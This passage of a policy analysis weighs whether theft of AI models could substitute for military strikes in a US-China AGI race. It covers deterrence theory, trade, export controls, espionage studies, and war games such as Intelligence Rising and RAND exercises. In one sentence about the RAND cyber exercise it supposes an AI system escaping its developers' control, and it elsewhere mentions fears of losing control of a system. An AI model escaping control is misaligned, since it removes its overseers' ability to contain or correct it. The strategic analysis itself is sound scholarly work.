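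Stokes's report lists military strikes among the options of a "laggard state". He writes that such a state could also sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltrating or hacking its facilities, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as calling missiles and bombs the final option and "the most dangerous". He still wants the government to consider whether strikes would be feasible, including before China has AGI. That would mean working out which buildings to hit, what weapons to use and how likely the strikes would be to start a general war.

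Stokes divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. Intervention is meant to stop China before it reaches AGI, while theft is for the phase when China has AGI and the United States does not. A government that followed this plan would decide about force first, and would steal because it had decided against an attack or because the attack had failed. For theft to replace war, the government would have to let China reach AGI because it was confident of stealing the technology afterwards.

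Stokes gives some reason to doubt that the United States could be so confident. For decades, the country has not organised its intelligence agencies to collect technological secrets, so it would need to begin preparing well before China pulled ahead. He has fewer doubts that the theft would be legitimate, given China's alleged record of stealing American technology.

His report also contains an argument for waiting. Stokes thinks AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might not be able to. If the process took years, a lagging state could let its rival reach AGI first and still have time to copy it.

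In China, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called the report "highly inflammatory". The newspaper noted that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later worked in the White House, and warned that some of the report's ideas could become government policy. A Chinese official who believed this would have a reason to hide data centres and prepare to retaliate, even if no American government ever adopted those ideas. TechRadar asks whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. If the justification is that a rival's AGI would threaten a country's survival, it is hard to see why only the United States could use it.

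### Would losing the race leave a nuclear power defenceless?

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into three claims that lead to two conclusions. Separating the claims is useful because someone can accept that superintelligence would be dangerous without accepting that any state would attack to prevent it. To attack, a lagging state would have to believe that losing the race would leave it defenceless, that an attack would work, and that it could bear the consequences.

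James Fearon, whose theory of war the previous section described, disputes the belief that AGI would leave a rival defenceless. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that AGI will not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, or build a perfect defence against them. Both tasks are enormously complex, and nobody could test a solution under realistic conditions. The defender could also respond with decoys, random movements, other ways of delivering its weapons and systems cut off from any network. Even a country with a far stronger economy and army could not safely invade a rival that had nuclear weapons.

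If Fearon is right, superintelligence is worth less to the leading state, and the lagging state has less to fear because it could lose the race and still deter an invasion. It would then have less reason to attack, whether or not it could steal the technology.

But a lagging state also has threats other than invasion to fear. Fearon himself thinks AGI could enable mass subversion that undermines social cohesion. He worries mainly about individuals and small groups, but a hostile government could presumably do the same. China could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a propaganda campaign or a loss of export markets. A government that feared losing power this way might want to stop the rival's project even if its own missiles were safe. But it would probably accept much less risk than a government that feared conquest.

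Nuclear weapons also make an attack on the leader more dangerous. Powell's rule for preventive war, set out in the previous section, can show how much difference this makes. As an invented example, suppose that a strike on data centres would destroy 3% of the stakes if it stayed limited and 50% if it led to full-scale war.

| Chance that the strike leads to full-scale war | Increase in the rival's chance of winning needed to make the strike worthwhile |
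|---|---|
| 0% | More than 3 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 8 percentage points |
| 25% | More than 17 percentage points |
| 50% | More than 36 percentage points |
| 100% | No increase is large enough |

A government that was sure it could control escalation would strike over a small shift in power. If it saw a one-in-four chance that a strike would lead to full-scale war, it would strike only if it expected a shift more than five times as large. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, then AGI probably wouldn't change the outcome of a war by that much. If he is wrong and AGI would let the leader disarm its rival, the shift could easily be large enough.

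### Would an attack achieve enough?

A strike would also have to slow the leader down enough to matter. The earlier estimate that a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months makes each doubling worth about three months, which suggests that a strike would have to halve the leader's compute to set it back by roughly three months.

An attack that destroyed half of the leading American laboratories' compute would shorten their expected lead by only about three months. Halving the lead would require destroying three-quarters of their compute. Distillation is estimated to halve the lead already, without any risk of war. Eliminating the lead would require destroying about 94% of the compute, which would mean hitting sites all over the United States.

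This estimate treats every chip as equally important, so it could be far too low for a strike at the right moment. Destroying a data centre that was about to finish training a decisive model could set the leader back by months. The attacker would need excellent intelligence to know which site to hit and when. Even then, the leader would probably have its code, research and copies of partly trained models stored elsewhere, and could continue on other chips.

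The leader could also retaliate against the attacker's data centres. A lagging state has fewer chips, so it might lose a larger share of its compute in the exchange and end up further behind. A state that still hoped to build superintelligence would therefore risk its own project by striking. A strike is more useful to a state that has given up on winning and only wants to delay the other side, perhaps to gain time for negotiations.

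Covert sabotage has some of the same limits, since developers can repeat a training run once they find the fault. But it costs much less than a strike, and the attacker may hope that the victim will blame its own engineers. A lagging state could therefore try it even if it expected to delay its rival by only a few weeks.

### Leaders act on what they believe

Governments would make these judgements with poor information and might get them wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the technology can do. Even if Fearon is right that no AI system could disarm a nuclear power, Chinese leaders may attack if they think an American system is about to do so.

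Miles Brundage, who contributed another of the papers, also warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces. He expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, which would leave governments little time to correct a mistaken belief.

Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when states know little about each other's progress. She argues that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten this period. Brundage thinks speed makes matters worse because competitors skip safety and security measures to save time. Both may be right, since a fast race leaves less time for suspicion to build up but makes an accident or a false alarm more likely while it lasts.

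Espionage could correct some of these mistakes. A government with a source inside the leading laboratory might learn that a rumoured breakthrough had failed, and call off plans for an attack. The source could also confirm that the breakthrough was real. The government would learn more by stealing the model, because its own engineers could test what the system can do. If the system was useful but far from all-powerful, the government would have less reason to panic.

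Mueller's point makes Fearon's conclusion less reassuring, but one exaggerated belief would not be enough to cause a war. Leaders would have to believe that AGI would be overwhelming, that it was close, that a strike would stop it and that the enemy's response would be bearable. Their military advisers would have good reason to question the last two. Governments that have bombed nuclear sites to stop a rival's programme have chosen countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. But leaders who hold one of these beliefs are likely to hold the others, because a frightened government that overestimates the danger may also persuade itself that it has a workable plan.

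### Resilience and restraint

A lagging state can also make itself harder to dominate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this approach to the United States. They want the country to make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This would help protect the country whether it was ahead or behind.

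If a lagging state could protect itself in this way, losing the race would be less of a disaster, and the state would have less reason to attack or steal. But it would have to prepare for weapons that nobody has yet seen, so it would probably want to know as much as possible about the leader's technology. Resilience might therefore well increase spying while reducing the risk of war.

Mueller describes three ways the leader in an AI race can avert an attack on its project. It can strengthen or hide its facilities so that an attack is unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage, because the leader may not be sure who was responsible. If the leader hides its facilities, the rival knows even less about what is going on inside them and may assume the worst.

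The offer could include an agreement to share technology. Theft would give the rival some of the same technology, but an agreement is more dependable, because the leader can supply working systems and the expertise to use them, and the rival does not have to break in again for each new model. An agreement also lets the leader ask for something in return, such as access for inspectors. A leader that knows its models are being stolen anyway might be more willing to accept such a deal.

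Katzke and Futerman would rather have both countries agree not to build superintelligence. They think states are in a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers that nobody races and would race only if it expected the other to. That is more hopeful than Root's prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better to cheat even if the other complied. Inspections could solve a trust dilemma by showing each side that the other was keeping its promise.

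Inspectors would need to recognise a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, are less optimistic about arms control. They argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so monitoring would expose economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

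Vaynman and Volpe's objection seems strong for the systems that companies sell today, because the same data centres could train them for either purpose. It is weaker for a huge state-run project. State control may make the project look more threatening, but it would also give inspectors something definite to look for.

### Would a laggard that can steal still strike?

If Chinese hackers could reliably copy the best American models, the case for bombing American data centres would be fairly weak. A strike would have to delay American laboratories by about seven months just to let China catch up, and only if China's own work continued undisturbed. Theft could give China an equally good model at once, with far less danger of war.

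The case for sabotage or strikes would be stronger if Chinese leaders feared a sudden leap in American AI. A stolen copy might arrive too late, or China might not have enough chips to use it properly. If they also thought that the first state to reach superintelligence could disarm every other, waiting to see whether the next theft succeeded would be too dangerous. A copy also wouldn't help if their main fear was that the Americans would lose control of the system.

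Bombing would probably not be China's first choice. Hackers with enough access to copy the current American model could also corrupt the training run for the next one, which would hold the United States back and help China catch up. If China didn't rely on theft, it would therefore find sabotage more tempting than war.

Sabotage is also risky, because a government that tolerates spying might not tolerate the repeated failure of its most important project, especially if it suspected that a strike would follow. It might retaliate against Chinese infrastructure, or shut the hackers out. Better security would prevent both theft and sabotage, because the hackers would use much the same access for each. If Chinese leaders still feared what the project would produce, they would be left with open force or whatever agreement they could get.

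## Trade and mutual dependence as a restraint on war

A war between the United States and China would end most of their trade, so both governments have a reason to avoid war even if they think they could keep it from going nuclear. A state that hacks a rival's laboratories can usually keep trading with that rival. War would also bring little plunder, because much of a modern economy's wealth lies in knowledge and supply chains that an army can't seize. If this is right, a lagging state that wants to catch up should prefer theft to war for economic reasons.

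### What war costs a trading country

Norman Angell, a British journalist, made the best-known early case that war does not pay in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that a country's wealth depended on credit and contracts, so a conqueror who tried to seize it would destroy most of it and ruin his own banks. He pointed out that investors paid more for the bonds of Belgium and Norway than for comparable bonds of Germany and Russia, so they evidently didn't think a large army made wealth safer. Angell claimed only that war was futile, though many people remember him as saying it had become impossible. The First World War did not prove him wrong, but it showed that governments will fight wars that ruin them.

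In bargaining theory, lost trade is a cost of war, but it doesn't guarantee peace. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that when one state has more to lose from fighting, its enemy may become more willing to escalate, so trade could make war either more or less likely. For example, if Beijing thought American companies could not manage without Chinese suppliers, it might take more risks in a crisis.

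Statistical studies disagree on whether trade reduces conflict, partly because they measure dependence differently. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, contrast the work of John Oneal and Bruce Russett with that of Katherine Barbieri. Oneal and Russett divided trade by GDP and found that countries that traded more had fewer military conflicts. Barbieri measured the share of each country's total trade that was with the other, and found that equal dependence reduced the risk of conflict while heavy dependence increased it.

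In their own test, Morelli and Sonno measure two countries' dependence on each other as their imports from each other divided by their total imports. If each imports 100 units, 10 of them from the other, their dependence is 20/200, or 10%. If each then doubles its imports from everyone else, their dependence falls to about 5%, although they trade as much with each other as before. Pairs with higher dependence had fewer military disputes four years later, both among neighbours and among all countries, and the result held when Morelli and Sonno controlled for other likely causes.

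The effect of trade weakens with distance, so it may be small for two countries on opposite sides of the Pacific. Morelli and Sonno cite other research that found the effect also depends on the kind of state. In one study, it disappeared or reversed depending on whether the countries were democracies.

In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) gives trade a smaller role. He finds that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states are all associated with fewer military disputes, and that they account for the peace usually credited to democracy. He measures free markets mainly by how easily money can cross a country's borders. When a leader threatens war, investors may pull their money out, and a leader who persists despite the losses shows that the threat is serious. This signal would help with the problem Fearon described, that states can't trust their rivals' claims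 of resolve. It would work less well for China, which restricts the movement of capital.

State control of AI might weaken the restraint further. Morelli and Sonno report that the political scientist Patrick McDonald found war to be more likely when trade barriers are high and the state owns a large part of the economy. Private businesses that would lose money in a war have reason to oppose it. A secret government laboratory has no customers, so it lacks the reason to oppose war that an AI company with customers abroad has.

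### Whether conquest pays

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) tested Angell's claim about plunder by studying occupations of industrial regions, such as Nazi Germany's occupation of Western Europe and the Soviet Union's of Eastern Europe. He found that a ruthless occupier could extract a great deal. Most people kept working because they needed to earn a living, and the occupier could control them with fairly few troops.

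Stephen Brooks argues in *Producing Security* (2005) that profiting from conquest has become much harder among the most advanced economies. Companies now spread their production over many countries, so an invader captures only part of it and loses access to the rest. The most valuable work also depends on skilled people, who can leave or do their jobs badly under occupation.

Brooks's argument suggests that states have more reason to steal than to conquer. An army that occupies a software company gains little, but a hacker can copy the company's code without disturbing the people who wrote it. As more of an economy's value is stored in files, states gain less from invasion and more from hacking, with AI models as the extreme case.

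Strategists who worry about war in an AI race mostly fear that a state would attack to stop a rival from gaining powerful AI, rather than to seize its wealth. Low returns to conquest would not discourage such an attack, though the loss of trade still might.

### When dependence pushes towards war

Realists, who think states care above all about their security, doubt that trade restrains war. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* summarises their view that interdependence makes states vulnerable, and that a vulnerable state may try to seize the resources and markets it needs.

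The political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile the two sides in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), which McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) discuss at length in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*. Copeland argues that the effect of dependence on war turns on how much trade a state expects in future. A dependent state has good reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but if it expects its partner to cut it off, it foresees its own decline and may fight while it still can.

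The usual example is Japan in 1941. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers, notes that many Japanese decision-makers thought they would probably lose the war.

Powell's rule for preventive war, used in the earlier sections, can show why expectations about trade matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limited war would destroy 3% of what is at stake and end trade worth another 10%. A state that expects to lose the trade anyway would count only the 3% as a loss from war.

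| Chance that trade ends even without a war | Expected cost of war, as a share of the stakes | Increase in the rival's chance of winning needed to make attack worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | More than about 15 percentage points |
| 50% | 8% | More than about 9 percentage points |
| 100% | 3% | More than about 3 percentage points |

If the lost trade would also weaken the state, its rival's chance of winning rises and the cost of war falls. An embargo on a vital good can therefore make war more likely in two ways.

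Copeland examined 40 crises and wars between great powers from 1790 to 1991. He says trade mattered in 30 of them and that his theory fits 26 of those (86.7%). According to Morelli and Sonno, he finds that realism fits about a third of the 30, while the liberal theory that trade keeps the peace fits only a tenth.

These figures damage the liberal theory much less than they seem to. Copeland chose periods that ended in a crisis or war, so he left out the cases where trade might have prevented one. Fordham mentions that relations between the United States and Britain stayed peaceful after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. He also objects that Copeland divides the Cold War into 11 cases but counts the Napoleonic Wars as one, and the percentages depend on such choices.

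Fordham nonetheless agrees that expected trade matters, and regards Copeland's theory as a better version of the liberal one, since the trade a state loses by going to war has always been the trade it would otherwise have had. A harder problem is knowing what leaders expect. Monteiro and Debs object that studies of this kind don't trace expectations to anything observable in the international system. Patrick Shea, another reviewer, asks how far ahead leaders look. A Chinese government might be calm if it thought only about next year's chip supply, but worried if it thought about 2035.

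### Chokepoints in the supply of AI

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how states can use trade networks against each other. Many networks run through a few hubs, and a government with power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for instance, SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, cut off Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and Europe.

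The supply of AI has several such chokepoints, and most of them put China at a disadvantage. The best known is the Dutch firm ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines. Since December 2024, American rules have also barred the sale to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips.

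China gets these chips partly by finding products and places that the rules don't cover. This year its firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are made for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. They also rent chips. Tencent has a deal to use top chips owned by the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet to the servers they had rented there could have taken months.

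Renting chips abroad leaves China more exposed than buying them. A chip in Beijing would keep working after an embargo, but Washington could press a data centre in Malaysia to close its Chinese customers' accounts overnight. The data centre's owner might also learn something about what those customers were training, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The recently tightened rules on rented chips have probably made China less confident of keeping its access.

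Doubts about future supply may also help explain why Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington approved the sales in January. Beijing may have accepted a slower start to avoid depending more on American chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues for selling more so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. His company would profit, but his argument has some strategic merit, since Washington can only threaten to cut off what China still buys.

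Chip sales to China do little to restrain the United States. Amazon has said it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next, so other buyers, mostly American, would buy any chips China didn't. China knows that Washington could end the trade at almost no cost.

Rare earths give China some leverage in return. These metals go into magnets, motors, weapons and chip-making equipment, and China refines around 90% of the world's supply. It began to require export licences for several of them in April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, and announced much wider controls that October. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month, and each side agreed to suspend some of its restrictions for a year. The threat of a cut-off led to a bargain, as the liberal theory predicts. But this was a fairly easy test of the theory, because neither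 government thought its survival was at stake.

China has also lived with tight limits on advanced chips since 2022 without attacking anyone. It had alternatives that Japan lacked in 1941, including a domestic industry that could make slightly worse chips. Its future restraint may depend on how much power computing gives a country. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) leave open whether compute will become a decisive resource for national power, and link the answer to the risk of pre-emption. If compute does become decisive, a chip embargo would start to resemble the oil embargo on Japan.

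### Taiwan's chip plants

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Some people call its plants a "silicon shield". They argue that China will not invade Taiwan because a war would wreck an industry China depends on, and that the United States would defend the island because it depends on that industry too.

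An invasion of Taiwan would certainly be expensive. Even if the chip plants survived the fighting, they could not run for long without their engineers and foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and software. This fits Brooks's view that conquest yields little when production is spread across countries. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan should go further and threaten to destroy the plants itself if China invaded.

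That threat would deter China only if it wanted Taiwan partly for the plants. The Chinese Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since 1949, long before the island made chips, and it might accept a severe economic loss to win what it regards as its own territory. Stealing American AI models would not weaken this motive either.

Export controls also weaken the deterrent effect of China's dependence on Taiwanese chips. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, but American rules already keep TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. If the plants stopped, China would therefore lose less of its AI supply than the United States. In an AI race, this could tempt China to cut off the American supply with a blockade, which would not require capturing a factory or striking American soil. Existing data centres would be unaffected, but American companies would struggle to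 build new ones.

The United States is reducing its dependence on Taiwanese chips by getting TSMC to build plants in Arizona. As those plants expand, a war over Taiwan will do less damage to American AI. China would then have less to gain from starting a war to cause that damage, but the United States would also have less reason to defend the island. For the next few years, the concentration of chip production in Taiwan probably makes both governments more cautious, but it could become a reason to act if one of them came to believe that the race was about to be decided.

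### Whether trade reduces theft

Even if trade prevents war, it may not prevent theft, and some kinds of trade seem to encourage it. *International trade and cyber conflict* (Akoto, 2021) divides trade into two types. In inter-industry trade, countries exchange different kinds of goods, such as minerals for computers. In intra-industry trade, they exchange the same kind, as when Germany and France sell each other cars.

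Akoto's theory is that a state's mix of inter-industry and intra-industry trade indicates how far it lags in proprietary knowledge. A state that sells raw materials and buys advanced equipment has more to learn from its partner than the reverse. He finds that more inter-industry trade goes with more state-sponsored cyber attacks, while more intra-industry trade goes with fewer. Both effects vary with each type's share of total trade. States with many high-tech industries, such as aerospace and computers, are also more prone to cyber espionage.

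In *Who spies on whom?*, Akoto (2024) uses data on pairs of countries around the world and finds that states become much less likely to target each other for economic espionage as the complexity of their products diverges. He thinks this is because a thief needs similar abilities to profit from what it takes. For example, a country without an aircraft industry can do little with the plans for a jet engine.

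The two findings are easier to reconcile if having similar industries and trading their products have different effects. Two countries that make similar products each have secrets the other can use. If they also trade those products freely, each can buy much of what it would otherwise steal and has more to lose from a quarrel. In AI, the United States and China are in the worse position, because each has an industry advanced enough to use the other's secrets, but the trade in chips runs mostly one way and Washington restricts it.

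Theft can also damage trade. Akoto (2025), in *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage*, recounts that American officials have justified tariffs on Chinese goods partly as a response to hacking. In a 2012 case he describes, hackers took trade secrets from SolarWorld, an American maker of solar panels, and Chinese firms then built competing products. But tariffs make trade more expensive without ending it, and the two countries continued to trade on an enormous scale. A state caught stealing can expect some economic harm, but much less than it would suffer in a war.

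### Export controls and the incentive to steal

Akoto expects decoupling, the attempt to cut economic ties with China, to make hacking worse. The rivalry between the two industries would remain, and Chinese intelligence agencies would work harder to steal what Chinese companies could no longer buy. He cites two earlier cases, neither of which involved hacking. South Africa secretly obtained nuclear weapons technology while under sanctions in the 1980s, and Israel covertly sought military technology during the arms embargoes of the 1960s.

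Yoo and Lee (2026), in *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, tested this idea statistically by checking whether the number of known state-sponsored cyber-espionage incidents differed when the target had imposed export sanctions on the attacker. They used 747,716 observations, covering every pair of countries from 2001 to 2020 and counting each direction separately.

In the main model, sanctions raise the expected number of incidents against the sanctioning country by about 153%. The estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to more than 400%. The increase ranges from roughly 96% to 187% in versions with different years, countries or datasets, so the direction of the effect seems fairly robust even if its size is not.

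Strategic rivalry matters far more. In the same model, rivals have roughly 140 times as many incidents as otherwise similar pairs of countries. This supports Akoto's view that rivalry drives most of the spying, and suggests that China would still steal AI even if the United States sold it every chip it wanted. Yoo and Lee's measure of how much two economies differ in complexity gives Akoto only partial support, because it has a clear effect only in the dataset that includes hackers who don't work for a state.

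A more serious weakness is that governments impose sanctions on countries they already distrust, and distrust also leads to spying. Yoo and Lee try to separate the effect of sanctions from that of distrust by first predicting which countries will face sanctions, using earlier sanctions, voting at the United Nations and dependence on trade. This works only if these factors affect espionage solely through sanctions. That is hard to believe of UN voting, since governments that constantly vote against each other probably also spy on each other more. Akoto's work implies that trade, too, affects espionage directly.

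Yoo and Lee's history of Chinese hacking is at best suggestive evidence that export controls encourage theft. The first major theft of technology in their data came in 2008, a year after the United States tightened its export rules, and known incidents fell in 2016 after a US-China agreement on commercial hacking. They also report that the Chinese group APT41 stepped up attacks on American semiconductor firms after the 2022 chip controls. But Chinese intrusions into American government computers were already increasing in 2006, and hackers everywhere became more capable over these years. The sanctions data also list China as a target only from 2017, although it faced many controls before then.

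A state under export controls has an additional reason to steal AI models, because stolen weights save it the computing power that training would have used. The scarcer the controls make China's chips, the more valuable that saving is, but the less China could do with a stolen model.

Yoo and Lee describe cyber espionage as a substitute for buying restricted technology, not for war. They don't examine whether any of the sanctioned states would have attacked if they had been unable to steal. Their figures are slight evidence against the idea that espionage replaces war, because pairs of countries in armed conflict have more espionage between them in all six versions of the model, though the difference is statistically significant in only two.

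If Copeland is right, theft may make war more likely through its effect on trade. Each theft that Washington discovers gives it another reason to tighten controls, and tighter controls make Beijing less confident that it can keep buying or renting American chips. China would then have more reason to steal and less trade to lose in a war. If the Chinese government noticed this, it might steal more selectively to protect its chip supply, but only while it believed that restraint would work.

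## War games, scenarios and forecasts

No government has yet had to choose between stealing and fighting to avoid losing an AI race, so researchers have put people in charge of invented governments and recorded what they did. Other researchers have run experiments on how people respond when a rival hacks them, which bears on whether a theft would lead to war.

### How players behave in a simulated race

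Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race between the United States and China. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players in four teams, representing the two governments and one technology company from each country.

Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or hacking a rival, and decides how to use its research capacity. It can keep these choices secret. All teams commit before they know what the others have chosen, and a facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Teams have separate scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI.

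Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how often players did things in words and give few numbers.

| What players did | How often |
|---|---|
| Stole model weights or research secrets | Among the most common actions in all the games |
| Sabotaged research by hacking | Widespread from early in the game |
| Attacked to stop the leader from finishing | "Quite a few" games |
| Invaded Taiwan, as China, to take its chip plants | About a third of the most recent games |
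| Used nuclear weapons | "A few" games |
| Agreed to slow down or build the technology jointly | Few games, and players often cheated |

Theft was clearly more common than war, so many games must have had theft without war. But in some games players did both, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a failure to prevent theft "one of the most likely catalysts" of a conventional or nuclear war late in a race.

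Theft was dangerous because players often neglected security and discovered near the end that a rival had copied their work. Surprisingly often, one side had the better AI and the other had the better hackers, so a single theft could change who was winning. Some thefts led to further attacks and others to negotiations. Sometimes nobody reacted, and both sides deployed the technology.

That last outcome avoids war but is still dangerous. Each team that deploys the technology rolls separately for the safety of its own system, and the story usually ends badly if any system is unsafe. If each system had a 20% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of two systems was unsafe would be 36%. A real copy would probably share many of the original's faults, so the two risks would not be fully independent, but a second government would still decide for itself how to use the copy.

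### Why the losing side attacked

Losing players attacked mainly because they thought the winner's AI would threaten their state's survival. Without a treaty protecting their independence, they had no reason to trust the winner, which is the commitment problem again. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see such a treaty as critical. But players who put off negotiating until the end seldom reached a satisfactory deal, and those who did often broke it within minutes.

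When American companies raced each other and neglected safety, the team playing China sometimes used force because it feared an accident, and theft could not have removed that fear.

China's players invaded Taiwan to get computing power, which they couldn't get by hacking, though they could still steal software during an invasion. They tried to seize the factories that make the chips and sometimes restarted production, but the previous section gave reasons to doubt that a real invader could. The invasions set American companies back but did not usually decide the race.

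Players could also leave open whether a hack was for theft or sabotage. In one example, China and the Chinese company Tencent hack Alphabet, Google's parent company, to stop its project, and plan to copy the technology if they get far enough into its systems.

### How much weight the games can bear

One could test whether theft replaces war by checking whether losing teams that stole the leader's technology attacked less often than losing teams that tried to steal it and failed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not make this comparison. They base their conclusions on the memories of three facilitators, who had written reports on only 17 of the 43 games.

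The three people who wrote the paper had also helped design the game and judged what happened in it. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions. One purpose of the game is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and the designers deliberately made the technology advance faster than they expected in reality.

The rules may also make players more aggressive than governments would be. Military and cyber power count towards victory, and a team that starts a war on the last turn doesn't have to face retaliation, a ruined economy or its own citizens, as a real government would.

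The players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America. At least 39 games included somebody who worked on AI or was training to, which probably made the technical decisions more realistic. But Western players were less comfortable playing China, and they may have been wrong about what Beijing would do when it was losing. This is a serious weakness because China is the country most likely to be behind.

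The finding that players steal is more reliable than the finding that they go to war. Theft fits what governments already do, and players stole under all three facilitators. Whether they attacked depended much more on the rules, on what they believed about the technology and on how the game ended.

### American advisers facing a Chinese project

RAND has run a series of two-hour exercises in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers during a crisis involving AGI. According to Girven, RAND had run 52 of them by October 2025, covering nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations at "hundreds".

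The scenario closest to a state-run race is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

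Players often recommended investing more and relaxing energy regulations. They also looked for ways to give American laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. These measures fit the fourth possible answer in the opening section, that a state worried about falling behind builds what it needs. The United States is unusually able to do this, so a country short of chips might choose differently.

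The risks players were willing to take depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage took riskier options more seriously, including some that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about the technology's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The players had the same intelligence reports, so their disagreement supports Karl Mueller's view that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can do.

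The players in these exercises were all advising the American president, so none of them had to manage China's response. The exercises are therefore much better evidence of what advice a president might get than of whether a crisis would end in war.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of another RAND exercise, in which players had to respond to a cyberattack. The right response depended on who was responsible, and the responses that made sense against different suspects were incompatible. Theft could cause a similar difficulty. A government that blamed China might threaten retaliation, while one that suspected its own AI system had escaped might want China's help to contain it.

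### Whether a hacked state hits back with force

Researchers disagree about what makes a state escalate after an attack. Some think the state responds only to the damage, so blacking out a city by hacking should provoke the same response as blacking it out by bombing. Others think the kind of weapon also matters, and that people treat hacking as less serious than bombing even when the damage is equal.

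Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in 2019 with survey experiments on the American public. They described attacks with comparable effects and varied whether the enemy had used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for cyberattacks. The Hoover Institution (2020) lists the study among the evidence for a "cyber threshold" between hacking and more violent forms of conflict.

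For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano surveyed 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel to see whether people use hacking as an alternative to force. Respondents had to handle a crisis between two invented nuclear powers, Green and Purple. These had similar military strength, a territorial dispute and a recent history of crises, all chosen to make escalation likely.

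Jensen and Valeriano varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could use cyber operations in response. They conclude that hacking gives states an "offramp" from escalation. Even respondents with more aggressive attitudes tended to avoid a military response when they could punish the other side by hacking it.

This is fairly direct evidence that hacking can take the place of force, but the hacking is meant to send a message or punish an opponent. A state that hacks a rival to show its anger can stop once it has made its point, but a state that is losing an AI race wants the technology, and it will still be losing if hacking doesn't provide it.

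Members of the public also have less to fear from a wrong decision than officials do. Jensen and Valeriano describe war games with government officials that Schneider studied between 2011 and 2016. The officials used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, because they feared that hacking would increase the risk of nuclear war. This doesn't look much like an offramp, since the officials saw these operations as part of a war already under way.

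The two results are easier to reconcile if the risk of escalation depends on what the hackers do. Disabling an enemy's systems in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack, while a limited operation against a less important target may look like a substitute for one. Stealing files is milder than either, as long as the victim can tell that the intruders only wanted to steal.

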